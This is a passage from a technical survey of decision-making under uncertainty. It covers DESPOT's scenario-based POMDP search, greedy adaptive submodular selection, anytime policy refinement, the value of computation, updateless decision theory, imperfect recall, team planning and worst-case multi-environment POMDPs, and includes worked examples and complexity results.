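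Under one scenario, each sequence of actions leads to one sequence of observations. There are |A|^D action sequences of length D, so K scenarios produce at most |A|^D · K paths, compared with (|A||O|)^D in the full tree. With 5 actions and 1.5 million possible observations, a full tree of depth 3 has about 4 × 10²⁰ paths, while 500 scenarios produce at most 62,500.

The planner has to search all the scenarios together. An older method, hindsight optimisation, finds the best plan for each scenario separately and averages the results. In the tiger problem, it would open the right-hand door whenever the scenario puts the tiger on the left, and the left-hand door otherwise. Every scenario would then be worth at least 10, so listening would look pointless. DESPOT puts all the scenarios in one tree, where the agent must take the same action in any two scenarios that have given it the same observations.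 Opening a door at the start then has the correct average value of about −45.

A policy may also do well only because it suits the particular scenarios drawn. In one example, an adventurer can drive four cells to a treasure worth between 101 and 150, but each move has a 50 per cent chance of wrecking his vehicle, which carries a penalty of 10. He reaches the treasure one time in 16, so it is better to stay put. A noisy sensor reports the treasure's value at each step. When the treasure had two possible values, planning with 500 scenarios always led to the right decision. With 50 possible values, only a few scenarios shared each sensor reading, and driving came out as the better choice in about half of the 1,000 trees built.

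DESPOT therefore maximises

V̂(π) − λ|π|,

where V̂(π) is the policy's average reward over the scenarios, |π| is the number of decision nodes in its policy tree, and λ is a penalty for each node. A large policy has to earn its extra nodes. In the example with 50 values, the average result was −6.06 without the penalty and 0, the optimum, with it.

DESPOT is guaranteed, with high probability, to do almost as well as any given policy π, apart from the loss due to depth, if the number of scenarios K is on the order of |π| · ln(|π||A||O|). Problems that have a small, good policy therefore need few scenarios, while others may need exponentially many.

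The bound is also very loose. With 500 scenarios, 5 actions, 30 observations and a depth of 90, it is uninformative at 95 per cent confidence even if π has only ten decision nodes, because it does not rule out a reward of zero. Ye and colleagues still got good results with 500 scenarios, so the theorem explains the reason for the penalty better than it explains the algorithm's performance.

The factor |A|^D also remains. At depth 90, a complete tree for 5 actions and 500 scenarios has about 4 × 10⁶⁵ nodes. DESPOT instead grows the tree one path at a time, keeping an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node. It follows the action with the highest upper bound and, roughly, the observation where the two bounds are furthest apart. A thousand of these paths add at most 590,000 nodes.

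Ye and colleagues compared the two algorithms on several problems, with one second of computing per move. In Tag, a robot chases a target that it can see only when they share a cell. Laser Tag adds a noisy range finder, and in Rock Sample a rover looks for valuable rocks. The last two columns show the average total reward.

| Problem | Hidden states | Possible observations | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
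| Tag | 870 | 30 | −7.14 | −6.23 |
| Laser Tag | 4,830 | about 1.5 million | −19.58 | −8.45 |
| Rock Sample, 15 × 15 | 7.4 million | 3 | 12.23 | 18.64 |
| Pac-Man | about 10⁵⁶ | 1,024 | 294.16 | 317.78 |
| Bridge | 10 | 1 | −20.00 | −7.40 |

An offline planner, SARSOP, did slightly better on Tag, with −6.03, but could not handle Laser Tag, the large Rock Sample problem or Pac-Man.

The comparison probably makes DESPOT look somewhat better than it is. Silver and Veness had reported 15.32 for POMCP on the same Rock Sample problem, and DESPOT had a better default policy in both versions of Tag. Pac-Man is a fairer test because both planners used the same default policy. DESPOT's lead there depended on the penalty, and it scored only 270 without it.

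The default policy can matter more than the search. In Pac-Man, a default policy that reacts to nearby ghosts scored 81 by itself, and DESPOT raised this to 318. With a default policy of always going north, DESPOT never scored above −8.

These figures are from 2016. Computers can now do a larger search in a second, but faster hardware does not remove the exponential terms. Ye and colleagues also ran DESPOT in real time on a self-driving golf cart among pedestrians, so approximate look-ahead was already practical for some tasks that no exact planner could handle.

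### When one step is enough

For some problems, looking one step ahead is provably good. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) study an agent that picks k items one at a time and sees each item's state after picking it. In their main example, the items are places to put a sensor, the state is whether the sensor works, and the aim is to cover as much area as possible.

Let ψ be what the agent has seen so far, and let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected gain from picking item e next. The problem is adaptive submodular if

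Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains everything in ψ and possibly more. In other words, waiting never makes an item more valuable. A new sensor adds less if working sensors already cover part of its area. If the earlier sensors failed, it adds as much as it would have at the start, but no more.

Suppose also that no item ever has a negative expected gain. Then the greedy policy, which always picks the item with the largest Δ, achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the expected value of the best policy with k picks.

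The proof bounds the gap between the best policy's value and the value the greedy policy has reached so far. If the agent now switched to the best policy and made all k of its picks, it would close the whole gap. By adaptive submodularity, none of those picks can be expected to add more than the best single item available now, so that item must close at least 1/k of the gap. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent. With 2k picks, the greedy policy is guaranteed at least 86 per cent of what the best policy achieves with k.

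No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in general unless P = NP. Under the same condition as the greedy policy's guarantee, an item's old Δ is an upper limit on its present one, so the policy can run faster by skipping any item whose old value is already too low. On data from 357 traffic sensors, this cut the number of calculations by a factor of 30 to 38.

The guarantee fails when items are valuable only in combination. Suppose a treasure lies in one of 1,024 places and a map to it has been torn in two, with neither half informative alone. With three picks, the best policy reads both halves and digs in the right place. The greedy policy compares only immediate gains. Reading half the map gains nothing, while digging has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the treasure, so it digs three times and succeeds about 0.3 per cent of the time. The condition fails because the value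 of digging in the right place rises from 1/1,024 to 1 once the agent has read both halves.

Golovin and Krause use a more elaborate treasure hunt to show that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of the best policy's value. Their version has many maps, all but one of them fake, and a puzzle whose solution identifies the real one but takes too long to find.

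The items' states must also stay the same whatever the agent picks. A doctor choosing among reliable diagnostic tests may meet this condition, because a test does not change the illness. But the doctor's original problem includes treatment, which does change the illness, so the 63 per cent guarantee does not cover that problem or POMDPs in general.

### Growing a policy one split at a time

An agent may have to act before it has finished planning. In *Flexible Policy Construction by Information Refinement*, Horsch and Poole give an algorithm that always has a complete policy ready and keeps improving it until someone interrupts. It starts with a policy that takes the same action in every situation. At each step it takes one branch of the policy, splits it according to the value of one more observation, and finds the best action for each value.

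One of their examples is whether to take an umbrella. The decision maker can look out of the window and listen to a radio forecast. Each source may indicate sun, cloud or rain, so a full table has nine entries, one for each pair of readings. Suppose taking the umbrella is worth 70 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 100 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. The probabilities below are invented.

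| View from the window | Probability | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cloudy | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rainy | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The overall chance of rain is 38 per cent. Without any information, her best action is to take the umbrella, which has a value of 70. If the tree splits on the view, she leaves the umbrella at home when the view is sunny, and the value rises to 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80.

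Suppose the radio forecasts sun, cloud and rain with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on dry days, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on wet days. Using the radio when the view is cloudy adds 0.6, because a forecast of sun makes it worth leaving the umbrella behind. Using it adds 0.4 when the view is sunny and nothing when the view is rainy. With two splits, the agent can therefore achieve 80.6 of a possible 81.

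Horsch and Poole tested the gradual algorithm on a standard problem about a used car, in which the buyer may order up to two tests before deciding. They measured effort in queries, each of which calculates one probability or expected value. After 6 queries, the algorithm's policy was to buy without testing, which was within about 3 per cent of the optimum. It found the optimal policy after 75 queries, compared with 113 for the usual backward method. But on random problems with eight yes-or-no observations, the backward method finished in 256 queries, before the gradual algorithm had come close to its final value. Comparing every possible split to find the best one slowed the gradual algorithm down too much.

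Horsch and Poole extended the method to problems with several decisions in *An Anytime Algorithm for Decision Making under Uncertainty*. An agent starts somewhere in a maze, senses only the walls next to it, and has ten moves to reach a goal. By the last move there are about 2⁶⁰ combinations of past readings and actions, and Horsch and Poole estimate that going through them all would have taken 23 billion years. With 20 splits and 2,280 queries, the algorithm found a policy that reaches the goal from 20 of 23 starting positions, or 87 per cent. The best policy reaches it from all 23. In three other mazes, the same agent's results were 9 to 30 per cent below the optimum.

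Like the greedy policy in the treasure hunt, this method can miss observations that are useful only together. If the right action depends on whether an odd or even number of sensors read 1, knowing only some of the readings doesn't help. The policy can then stay at or below half the optimal value until one of its branches uses every observation.

### When to stop thinking

More computing may improve the policy, but it takes time. In their book *Do the Right Thing*, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat a computation as an action with its own expected utility. Its value is the expected improvement in the agent's later actions, minus the utility lost to the delay.

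Suppose the doctor's search has so far given estimates of 0.80 for treating and 0.78 for waiting. Another minute of search would change the estimate for waiting to 0.84 or 0.72, with equal probability. In the first case she would switch to waiting and gain 0.04, and in the second she would treat as planned. The expected gain from the minute is ½ × 0.04 = 0.02, and she should continue if the delay would lose her less than that. If the new estimate could only be 0.79 or 0.77, she would treat in either case and gain nothing from the extra minute.

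In the umbrella example, suppose each split reduces the value by 0.5 because it makes her later for work. In *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, Horsch and Poole (2013) call the value after this subtraction the comprehensive value.

| Splits | Value of the policy | Cost of computing | Comprehensive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.5 | 79.5 |
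| 2 | 80.6 | 1.0 | 79.6 |
| 3 | 81 | 1.5 | 79.5 |

She should stop after two splits, even though a third would improve the policy.

She cannot fill in this table without doing the computing she hopes to avoid, because the gain from a split is known only after the split. Calculating whether a split is worthwhile also takes time, and so does deciding whether to do that calculation. Horsch and Poole accept that reasoning about when to stop is useful only if it takes less time than the planning it controls, so they use a crude estimate that needs almost none.

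They assume that whatever value is still missing is spread evenly over the branches that the algorithm could split next:

estimated gain = (estimated optimal value − current value) / number of branches left to split.

A linear formula, fitted to the solutions of 100 small random problems, estimates the optimal value. Its inputs are the current policy's value and a score that the algorithm has already calculated for choosing its next split. Solving the 100 problems takes heavy computation, but this happens only once, before the agent faces any real decision.

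The rule makes mistakes even with a perfect estimate of the optimum. After the first split in the umbrella problem, three branches remain and the value is 1 unit below the optimum, so the estimated gain is 0.33. Because that is less than 0.5, the rule stops one split too early, though this loses only 0.1. In one of Horsch and Poole's maze problems, the comprehensive value was highest after 3 splits, but the rule continued for 10. With a formula fitted to small mazes instead of random problems, it continued for 6.

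Unlike a rule that counts only immediate gains, this one can keep splitting when the next split looks useless, because it counts the missing value as a whole. This helps when a split that adds no value by itself makes a later one valuable, as with the two halves of the map.

DESPOT's search already keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value at the root. The gap between them limits how much more searching the same scenarios could add to the penalised value. The search stops when the gap is small enough or its second of planning time runs out. Neither test makes the best possible use of time, but each only compares two numbers, so the agent does not need to calculate whether the test is worth running.

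## When choices at different histories cannot be made separately

Backward induction fills in a policy one entry at a time. This works only if the best entry on one branch doesn't depend on the entries on the others. The entries do depend on each other if a predictor reads the whole policy, if the agent forgets, if teammates cannot share their observations, or if the agent wants to do well in the worst case rather than on average. The agent then has to choose the entries together, and the computation this takes varies a great deal between these cases.

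### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Both versions of updateless decision theory (UDT) judge options by the agent's prior, and they differ in what they compare. Under UDT 1.0, an agent that receives input X compares its possible outputs. In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of output Y is

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where E runs over the ways the world might go, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the agent's algorithm returns Y on input X. UDT 1.1 compares complete mappings f from inputs to outputs:

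EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E).

With 30 possible inputs and two possible outputs, UDT 1.0 compares the two outputs when an input arrives, while UDT 1.1 compares all 2³⁰ (about a billion) mappings from inputs to outputs. In counterfactual mugging, an agent using either version pays, because the payoff depends only on the output chosen for tails.

In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), Wei Dai, who devised UDT, gave a case where UDT 1.0 fails. Two copies of an agent run the same algorithm. One receives input 1 and the other receives input 2, and each must output A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their outputs differ and nothing if they match. Both copies want to maximize the total.

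Under UDT 1.0, the copy with input 1 must estimate the results of outputting A and B, which depend on what the other copy outputs. If it expects the other copy to give the same output, both options are worth 0. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to output A or B, both are worth 10. The options tie in either case, so a tie-breaking rule such as "take the first letter" makes both copies output A, and they get nothing.

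Under UDT 1.1, each copy compares four mappings from inputs to outputs. A mapping that gives the same output on both inputs is worth 0, and one that gives different outputs is worth 20. Two mappings tie at 20, but both copies run the same comparison and break the tie in the same way. Both choose "A on input 1, B on input 2", and each gives the output it lists for its own input.

UDT 1.0 could also succeed with better probabilities. If the copy with input 1 is certain that the other will output B, and the copy with input 2 is certain that the other will output A, both choose correctly. But the opposite certainties would work equally well, and nothing in the problem favours either pair, so whoever picks the function M would be making the joint choice that UDT 1.0 leaves out.

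The same problem can arise without a tie. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. The table shows what each wins.

| | Bob presses 1 | Bob presses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Alice presses 2 | 0 | 200 |

To turn this into a choice of policy, suppose a coin sends a single agent to room A or room B, and a predictor reads both entries of its policy before paying out. Pressing 1 in both rooms is worth 100, and changing either entry alone reduces this to 0. The policy is locally optimal, meaning no change at a single history improves it, but it is not globally optimal, because changing both entries raises the value to 200. An agent that assumes it would press 1 in room B will also press 1 in room A.

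If the two rooms look exactly alike, this problem does not arise. The policy has only one entry, so even an agent that follows UDT 1.0 can see that pressing 2 is worth 200.

### One good policy among billions

A predictor who reads k entries, each with two possible actions, can attach a different payoff to each of the 2ᵏ combinations. In the extreme case, the environment rewards only one policy, π*. For the doctor, the last test would then come back negative if her protocol matched π* in every entry, and positive otherwise.

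Suppose a searcher can submit any policy and learn its expected utility, but knows nothing else about the environment. Each failed test then rules out only the policy tested. With K policies, the searcher needs K − 1 tests in the worst case, after which only π* is left. Testing policies in random order takes about K/2 tests on average. For the six-day course, this average search takes 146 years at a billion tests a second. This lower bound on the number of tests does not rely on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption.

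In an ordinary environment, each test provides much more information. A policy's expected utility over the five-day course is a sum of contributions from at most 1,024 paths of actions and observations. Each test gives one linear equation in these unknown contributions, so 1,024 well-chosen tests are enough to calculate the expected utility of all 2.1 billion policies.

Improving a policy one entry at a time does not help either when only π* earns a reward. The six-day policy has 63 entries, so exactly 63 policies are a single change away from π*. Any policy other than π* and these 63 has a value of 0, as do all its neighbours, so it is locally optimal.

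The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes the searcher cannot read a description of the environment. A full description of an arbitrary policy-dependent environment is at least as long as the list of policies, so checking every policy is not slow relative to the length of that input. A planner that can read the description could also look up which policy earns the reward.

This difficulty arises when the environment is a black box or a short program. For example, an environment can be built from a logical formula with 60 variables. The agent first observes a number from 1 to 60, then answers "true" or "false". A predictor has already read all 60 entries of the policy, and the outcome is good if together they make the formula true. The program for this environment is hardly longer than the formula, but finding the best policy means solving satisfiability. There are 2⁶⁰ policies,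 even though the agent makes only one decision. In an ordinary environment with the same tree, 60 separate comparisons would be enough.

Real predictors may be much easier to deal with. A bank that only wants to know whether a borrower would repay looks at very few entries in the policy, so the agent can try every combination of those. The one-policy argument rules out a fast method that works for all policy-dependent environments, so a practical method has to assume something about which entries predictors look at.

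### A driver who forgets

Entries can also depend on each other when nobody predicts anything. In an example Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, an absent-minded driver is driving home on a road with two exits. The first leads to a bad neighbourhood, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. His policy therefore has a single entry, which he may use twice.

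If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected utility is

EU(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Unlike an agent with perfect recall, the driver needs to randomise, and to get more than 1 he has to toss a new coin at each exit. A single toss at the start would fix the same action at both exits, so his expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1, which is never more than 1.

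Backward induction cannot start here because the policy has one entry for both the first and last decisions. The driver also cannot weigh the two exits without knowing his own policy, because he always reaches the first but reaches the second only with probability p, the number he is trying to choose.

In other games with imperfect recall, expected utility is also a polynomial in the player's probabilities, because the probability of each outcome is the product of the player's and chance's probabilities along the path. If the player can use an entry several times on one path, its probabilities appear with powers. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver with three crossings who earns 6 only by leaving at the third. If the driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e at each crossing, the expected utility is 6c²e. The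 best choice is again c = 2/3, which gives 8/9, while both deterministic policies give 0.

The best probability can be irrational. If this driver instead earns 1 for leaving at either the second or the third exit, the expected utility is c − c³, which is highest at c = 1/√3.

The translation also works in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that any polynomial is the expected utility of some game with imperfect recall. In outline, chance picks one term of the polynomial, and the player then makes one choice for each variable in that term without knowing which term it is. A general method for finding the best strategy would therefore also maximise polynomials over sets of probabilities.

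Even polynomials of degree two can be hard to maximise. Suppose a player has to name a guest at a party, forgets the answer, and then has to name a guest again. She wins if she has named two different people who know each other. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that an optimal strategy is to pick with equal probabilities from the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. If that group has k members, she wins with probability 1 − 1/k. Her maximum probability of winning therefore determines k, which is NP-hard to find.

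A rough answer would not settle it, because groups of 100 and 101 people give winning probabilities that differ by only 0.0001. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always approximate the best payoff to within a fraction ε of the payoff range in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, even if the game tree has depth 3 and the player has a single information set. Their proof relies on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

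Forgetting makes the problem NP-hard even when the player never uses the same entry twice in one run. This holds even for trees of depth 4 with two actions at each information set. In games without such repeats, expected utility is linear in the probabilities of any one entry when the others are fixed, so at least one of the best policies is deterministic. A deterministic policy is a list of actions no longer than the tree, and an algorithm can calculate its value quickly. Finding the best deterministic policy is therefore NP-complete.

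Gimbert and co-authors proved in 2020 that if the player may randomise, deciding whether some strategy reaches an exact target is ∃ℝ-complete. Tewolde and colleagues list the problem as NP-complete again if even an exponentially small error is allowed. An algorithm can then round irrational probabilities to a manageable number of digits.

All these results measure time relative to the size of the full game tree, so the difficulty comes from the forgetting. Designers still make programs forget on purpose. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em used simplified versions of the game in which the player forgets unimportant details of earlier play, which left room for a more detailed model of the current situation. The worst-case results were not an obstacle because the programs did not need an exact optimum.

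### Teams that cannot share what they see

Suppose two doctors treat the same patient but cannot talk to each other. Each sees only the result of her own test, and the four combinations of results are equally likely. The patient needs exactly one dose if at least one test is positive, and none if both are negative.

A single doctor who saw both results would get all four cases right, but the two doctors working separately can get at most three. If neither doctor treats when both tests are negative, then neither can ever treat after a negative result. Each must therefore treat after a positive result, in case the other's test was negative. But then the patient gets two doses when both tests are positive.

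The best entry for one doctor depends on the other's policy. After a positive test, the first doctor should treat if the second never treats, but not if the second always treats.

Mathematically, such a team is a single player with imperfect recall, who decides for the first doctor, then forgets that doctor's test and action before deciding for the second. Tewolde and colleagues use this connection in one of their hardness proofs, which starts from games where all players receive the same payoff. Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern showed in 2001 that finding the best joint strategy in such games is NP-complete.

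A game about a formula illustrates the difficulty. A referee picks a clause at random and shows it to the first player, who must give its variables values that make it true. The referee also picks one variable from that clause and shows it to the second player, who gives it a value. The team wins if both players give that variable the same value.

The second player's policy assigns a value to every variable in the formula. If some assignment satisfies the formula, both players can follow it and always win. Otherwise, the second player's assignment makes at least one clause false. When the referee picks that clause, the first player must disagree with the second on at least one of its variables. With m clauses of three variables each, the team then loses with probability at least 1/(3m). Finding out whether the team can always win is therefore the same as solving satisfiability.

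When the team acts over many steps, the problem becomes much harder. A decentralised POMDP has one hidden state and one shared reward, but each agent receives its own observations. Bernstein and co-authors proved that planning for such a team over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, even with two agents.

NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Here the proof is a policy for each agent that gives an action for every history the agent might see. Because NEXP includes all problems solvable in exponential time, planning for a team provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

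For a single agent, an algorithm can save memory by erasing each branch when it is done. It cannot do this for a team, because the second agent's policy entry for a given history applies on every branch where she sees that history, whatever the first agent has seen. The algorithm must keep each entry after the first branch so that it can use the same one on the others, and there can be exponentially many entries to store.

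The proof by Bernstein and co-authors uses this in a tiling puzzle on a huge board, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Each of two agents receives the position of one square, one bit at a time, and must then name the tile there. The team incurs a penalty if the agents name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. Thirty bits can specify any of about a billion squares. The agents can be sure of avoiding penalties only if their policies contain a correct tiling of the whole board.

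Copies that cannot tell themselves apart are limited further. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) describes a game in which two identical self-driving taxis each choose between two options. The team earns 1 if they choose the same option and 2 if they choose different ones. If both taxis must follow the same policy and have nothing to tell them apart, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Dai's two copies can do better because one receives a 1 and the other a 2. The paper also states that searching through all the joint plans is infeasible in any sufficiently complex game. Even with only two options each, 30 taxis have over a billion possible combinations.

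### The worst of several environments

Sometimes an agent has several models of the world and no good way to assign probabilities to them. It may then look for the policy whose lowest expected utility across the models is highest. Under this objective, the best choice on one branch can depend on the choices made on others, even if the agent remembers everything and every model is an ordinary environment.

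Suppose the doctor knows that an infection comes from one of two strains. Drug X cures only strain 1, and drug Y cures only strain 2. Before choosing, she sees the result of a test that is positive half the time for either strain, so it doesn't help her tell which one the patient has.

| Drug after + | Drug after − | Chance of a cure, strain 1 | Chance of a cure, strain 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
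| X | X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X | Y | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Y | X | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Y | Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the test is positive or negative, both drugs have a worst case of 0 if she considers that result alone. This gives her no reason to use different drugs after the two results, but only a policy that does so guarantees a chance of ½. As in Dai's example, she has to choose the two entries together, because she averages over the branches before taking the minimum over the strains, and reversing that order gives a different answer. If she had a probability for each strain, she could choose the best drug on each branch separately.

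In this example, the doctor uses the result of the useless test as she would a coin flip. Without the test, she would have to randomise, even though she has perfect recall.

The general model is a multi-environment POMDP, a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best worst-case value across the environments is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as finding the best value for a single POMDP. With n environments, the agent never needs to randomise over more than n deterministic policies. The simplest algorithm guesses all n policies in full and checks them, which shows only that the problem is in NEXP.

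To save memory, Brice and colleagues guess each policy one action at a time. After finishing a branch, the algorithm keeps its expected reward in each of the n environments and erases the actions. This works because only those n numbers link the branch to the rest of the policy. In a team, branches are also linked because they have to share entries.

Easier types of POMDP do not always stay easy when there are several environments. The table combines results that Bovy and colleagues prove or collect.

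| Type of problem | One environment | Worst case over several |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| Blind | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Deterministic POMDP | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Intermittently observable | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General POMDP | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General POMDP, using only the latest observation and the date | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

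The jump for Markov decision processes is the largest. The agent still sees the state at every step but not which environment it is in, and its whole history may contain clues about that. Bovy and colleagues explain the pattern by imagining that someone picks the environment at random and keeps it secret. The agent then faces one larger POMDP, with the environment as part of the hidden state. This larger problem is blind if the original problems were blind and deterministic if they were deterministic, but it is not fully observed even if they were.

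In the last row, the agent has a reason to randomise because of the worst case, but it has too little memory to pick a whole policy at random at the start and stick to it, so it has to make a separate random choice at each step. The probabilities of these choices multiply along each path, which gives a polynomial much like the absent-minded driver's.

Brice and colleagues also tested a faster algorithm. Backward induction keeps one number for each history, but this algorithm keeps a list of reward vectors, each with one number per environment. It drops a vector only if another is at least as good in every environment. In the example of the two strains, it has to keep the vectors for both drugs after each test result, because (1, 0) is better in one environment and (0, 1) is better in the other. In the worst case, these lists grow as fast as the number of policies, so the algorithm may need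 exponential memory.

On a robot navigation problem with 48 states and two environments, the algorithm took 0.02 seconds for two steps and 15 minutes for six. An earlier program by Bovy and others took five minutes for two steps and did not finish six within the one-hour limit. The new algorithm also solved a five-step problem with 574 states and 35 environments in 13 minutes. The number of steps affected the running time more than the number of states or environments did, and the longest problem solved in any experiment had seven steps.

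## Improving a policy one history at a time

An agent that cannot compare every policy can start from one policy and look for actions in it worth changing. In *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Diffractor (2024) uses this idea to try to build a version of updateless decision theory for agents with limited computation. The agent judges an action by its effect on the whole tree, including branches it will never see, but it chooses only the action at the history it has reached and treats the rest of its policy as fixed. The result is usually a locally optimal policy at best. Much of the reduction in computation comes from restricting how the environment may respond to the policy.

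### Environments in which effects add up

In a general policy-dependent environment, the effect of one entry can depend on all the others. In a locally affine environment, each entry makes its own separate contribution to the probability of an observation, and the contributions add up. Policies may randomise here, so write π(a | h′) for the probability of action a at history h′. For every history h and next observation o,

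e(π, h)(o) = c(h, o) + Σ w(h, o, h′, a) · π(a | h′),

where c and w are fixed numbers and the sum runs over all histories h′ and actions a.

Counterfactual mugging has this form because the chance of winning the prize after heads equals the probability of paying after tails. Raising the probability of paying by 0.1 therefore always raises the chance of winning by 0.1. The environment that rewards a single policy π* does not have this form, because changing one entry affects the reward only when all the other entries already match π*.

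The doctor's problem with the weakening drug is locally affine only if the history includes her actions. At history h, the chance that she takes action a and then sees result o is then π(a | h) · P(o | h, a), which depends on the policy only through its entry for h. Any ordinary environment becomes locally affine when actions are included in the history.

The restriction makes the description much shorter. A function of three yes-or-no entries generally takes eight numbers, one for each combination. If the effects add up, a constant and three weights are enough. A general environment needs a distribution for every pair of a policy and a history, or about

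|A|^(|O|ⁿ) × |O|^(n+1)

numbers. A locally affine one needs a weight for each action at each history, for every observation that could follow every history, or about |A||O|^(2n+1). With two actions, two observations and n = 10, the first formula gives 2¹⁰³⁵, about 3.7 × 10³¹¹, and the second gives 2²², about 4.2 million.

An environment that is not locally affine has a locally affine approximation near any chosen baseline policy, just as a curve has a tangent at each point. Far from the baseline, the approximation can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. For example, in the six-day course where only π* succeeds, the approximation around π* gives a chance of success of 1 − d after changes to d entries. This is correct for d = 0 and d = 1, but gives −1 for d = 2. The posts therefore use the term "strong locally affine" only for environments whose probabilities are always valid.

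### Measuring influence

The weights show which entries matter for which observations. With two actions and two observations, both labelled 0 and 1, let x(h′) be the probability of action 1 at h′. The chance that a 1 comes next after h is then

P(1 | h) = c_h + Σ m_h(h′) · x(h′), with h′ running over all histories.

The influence of h′ on h is the absolute value of m_h(h′). If the influence is 0.03, switching the action at h′ changes the chance of a 1 after h by three percentage points. The influence measure of h is the list of these influences for all h′.

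If the probabilities are always valid, the influences on any one history add up to at most 1. Choosing action 1 wherever m_h is positive and action 0 wherever it is negative makes P(1 | h) as large as possible, and the opposite choices make it as small as possible. The difference between these two probabilities is the sum of all the influences, and two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. In a ten-day course with 1,023 histories, a few entries may have a large influence on the first test, or many may have a tiny influence, but hundreds cannot each decide the result.

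This bound also limits how powerful the predictors in such an environment can be. Before each observation, the environment can pick at most one history at random, in proportion to its influence, run the agent there once, and let the agent's action determine the observation. Omega does this when it runs the agent on tails. A strong locally affine environment can't contain a predictor that has to compare two entries before it responds, unless the comparison is spread over several observations.

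Influence also helps show how much an action can affect expected utility. Let μ(h) be the probability of reaching h, and suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The action at h′ can change the expected utility from what follows h by at most about μ(h) times its influence on h. It can change the expected utility from its ordinary consequences, which come after h′, by at most μ(h′).

For example, if ten tests each have two equally likely results, any particular sequence of results has probability 1/1,024. If the entry for that history shifts the probabilities of the first test's results by one percentage point, its effect through the first test is limited to 0.01, about ten times the limit on its effect through everything after the ten tests. A doctor who reaches that history may therefore choose her action mainly for its effect on a test that is already over. This is why influence measures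 are useful for studying whether an agent stays bound by its early mistakes.

### The Surprise Game

Expected utility may not be affine even when probabilities are. In the Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting gives a reward of 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The chance that the monster is prepared equals p, the probability that the agent fights.

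The chance of a fight is p, and the chance of winning one is 1 − p. Both change in a straight line with p, so the environment is locally affine. But the agent has to fight and then win, so the two probabilities multiply:

EU(p) = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. An agent that never fights gets 1/2, and one that always fights gets 0.

The value of fighting therefore depends on how likely the agent was to fight anyway. In longer problems, the probability of a completed history is a product of up to n affine functions of the policy, each of which can involve different entries, so expected utility is a polynomial, as it was for the absent-minded driver. Finding its global maximum is hard for the same reasons. If expected utility were affine in the policy, the agent could choose each entry separately and UDT 1.0 would be optimal.

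### Following the gradient

The alternative is gradient ascent, which Meuleau and colleagues used for small controllers. Here the agent applies it to a guess at its whole policy. In effect, the versions of the agent at different histories form a team with a shared goal, and each makes a small improvement given what it expects the others to do.

In the Surprise Game, the slope of expected utility is 0.5 − 2p. If the agent starts at p = 0 and changes p by a quarter of the slope at each step, p goes to 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.21875, halving its distance from 1/4 each time.

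Gradient ascent also works in Wei Dai's game, where two copies with different inputs are rewarded only if their outputs differ. Small steps make any initial difference between the copies' probabilities of choosing A grow until one copy always chooses A and the other always chooses B. If the probabilities start exactly equal, they stay equal, and both copies end up choosing A with probability 1/2.

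The posts also describe a cruder rule, in which the agent calculates the slope once, at its current estimate of its own policy, and takes the action that the slope favours. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it thinks its probability of fighting is below 1/4, and otherwise takes the safe reward.

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of its own behaviour is accurate. An agent whose estimate stayed well below 1/4 would always fight and get nothing. The estimate is meant to come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from its errors. The agent would fight whenever the inductor put the chance of a fight well below 1/4, which would raise the estimate, and play safe whenever it put the chance well above 1/4, which would lower it. The estimate should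 therefore settle near 1/4, with the agent fighting about a quarter of the time.

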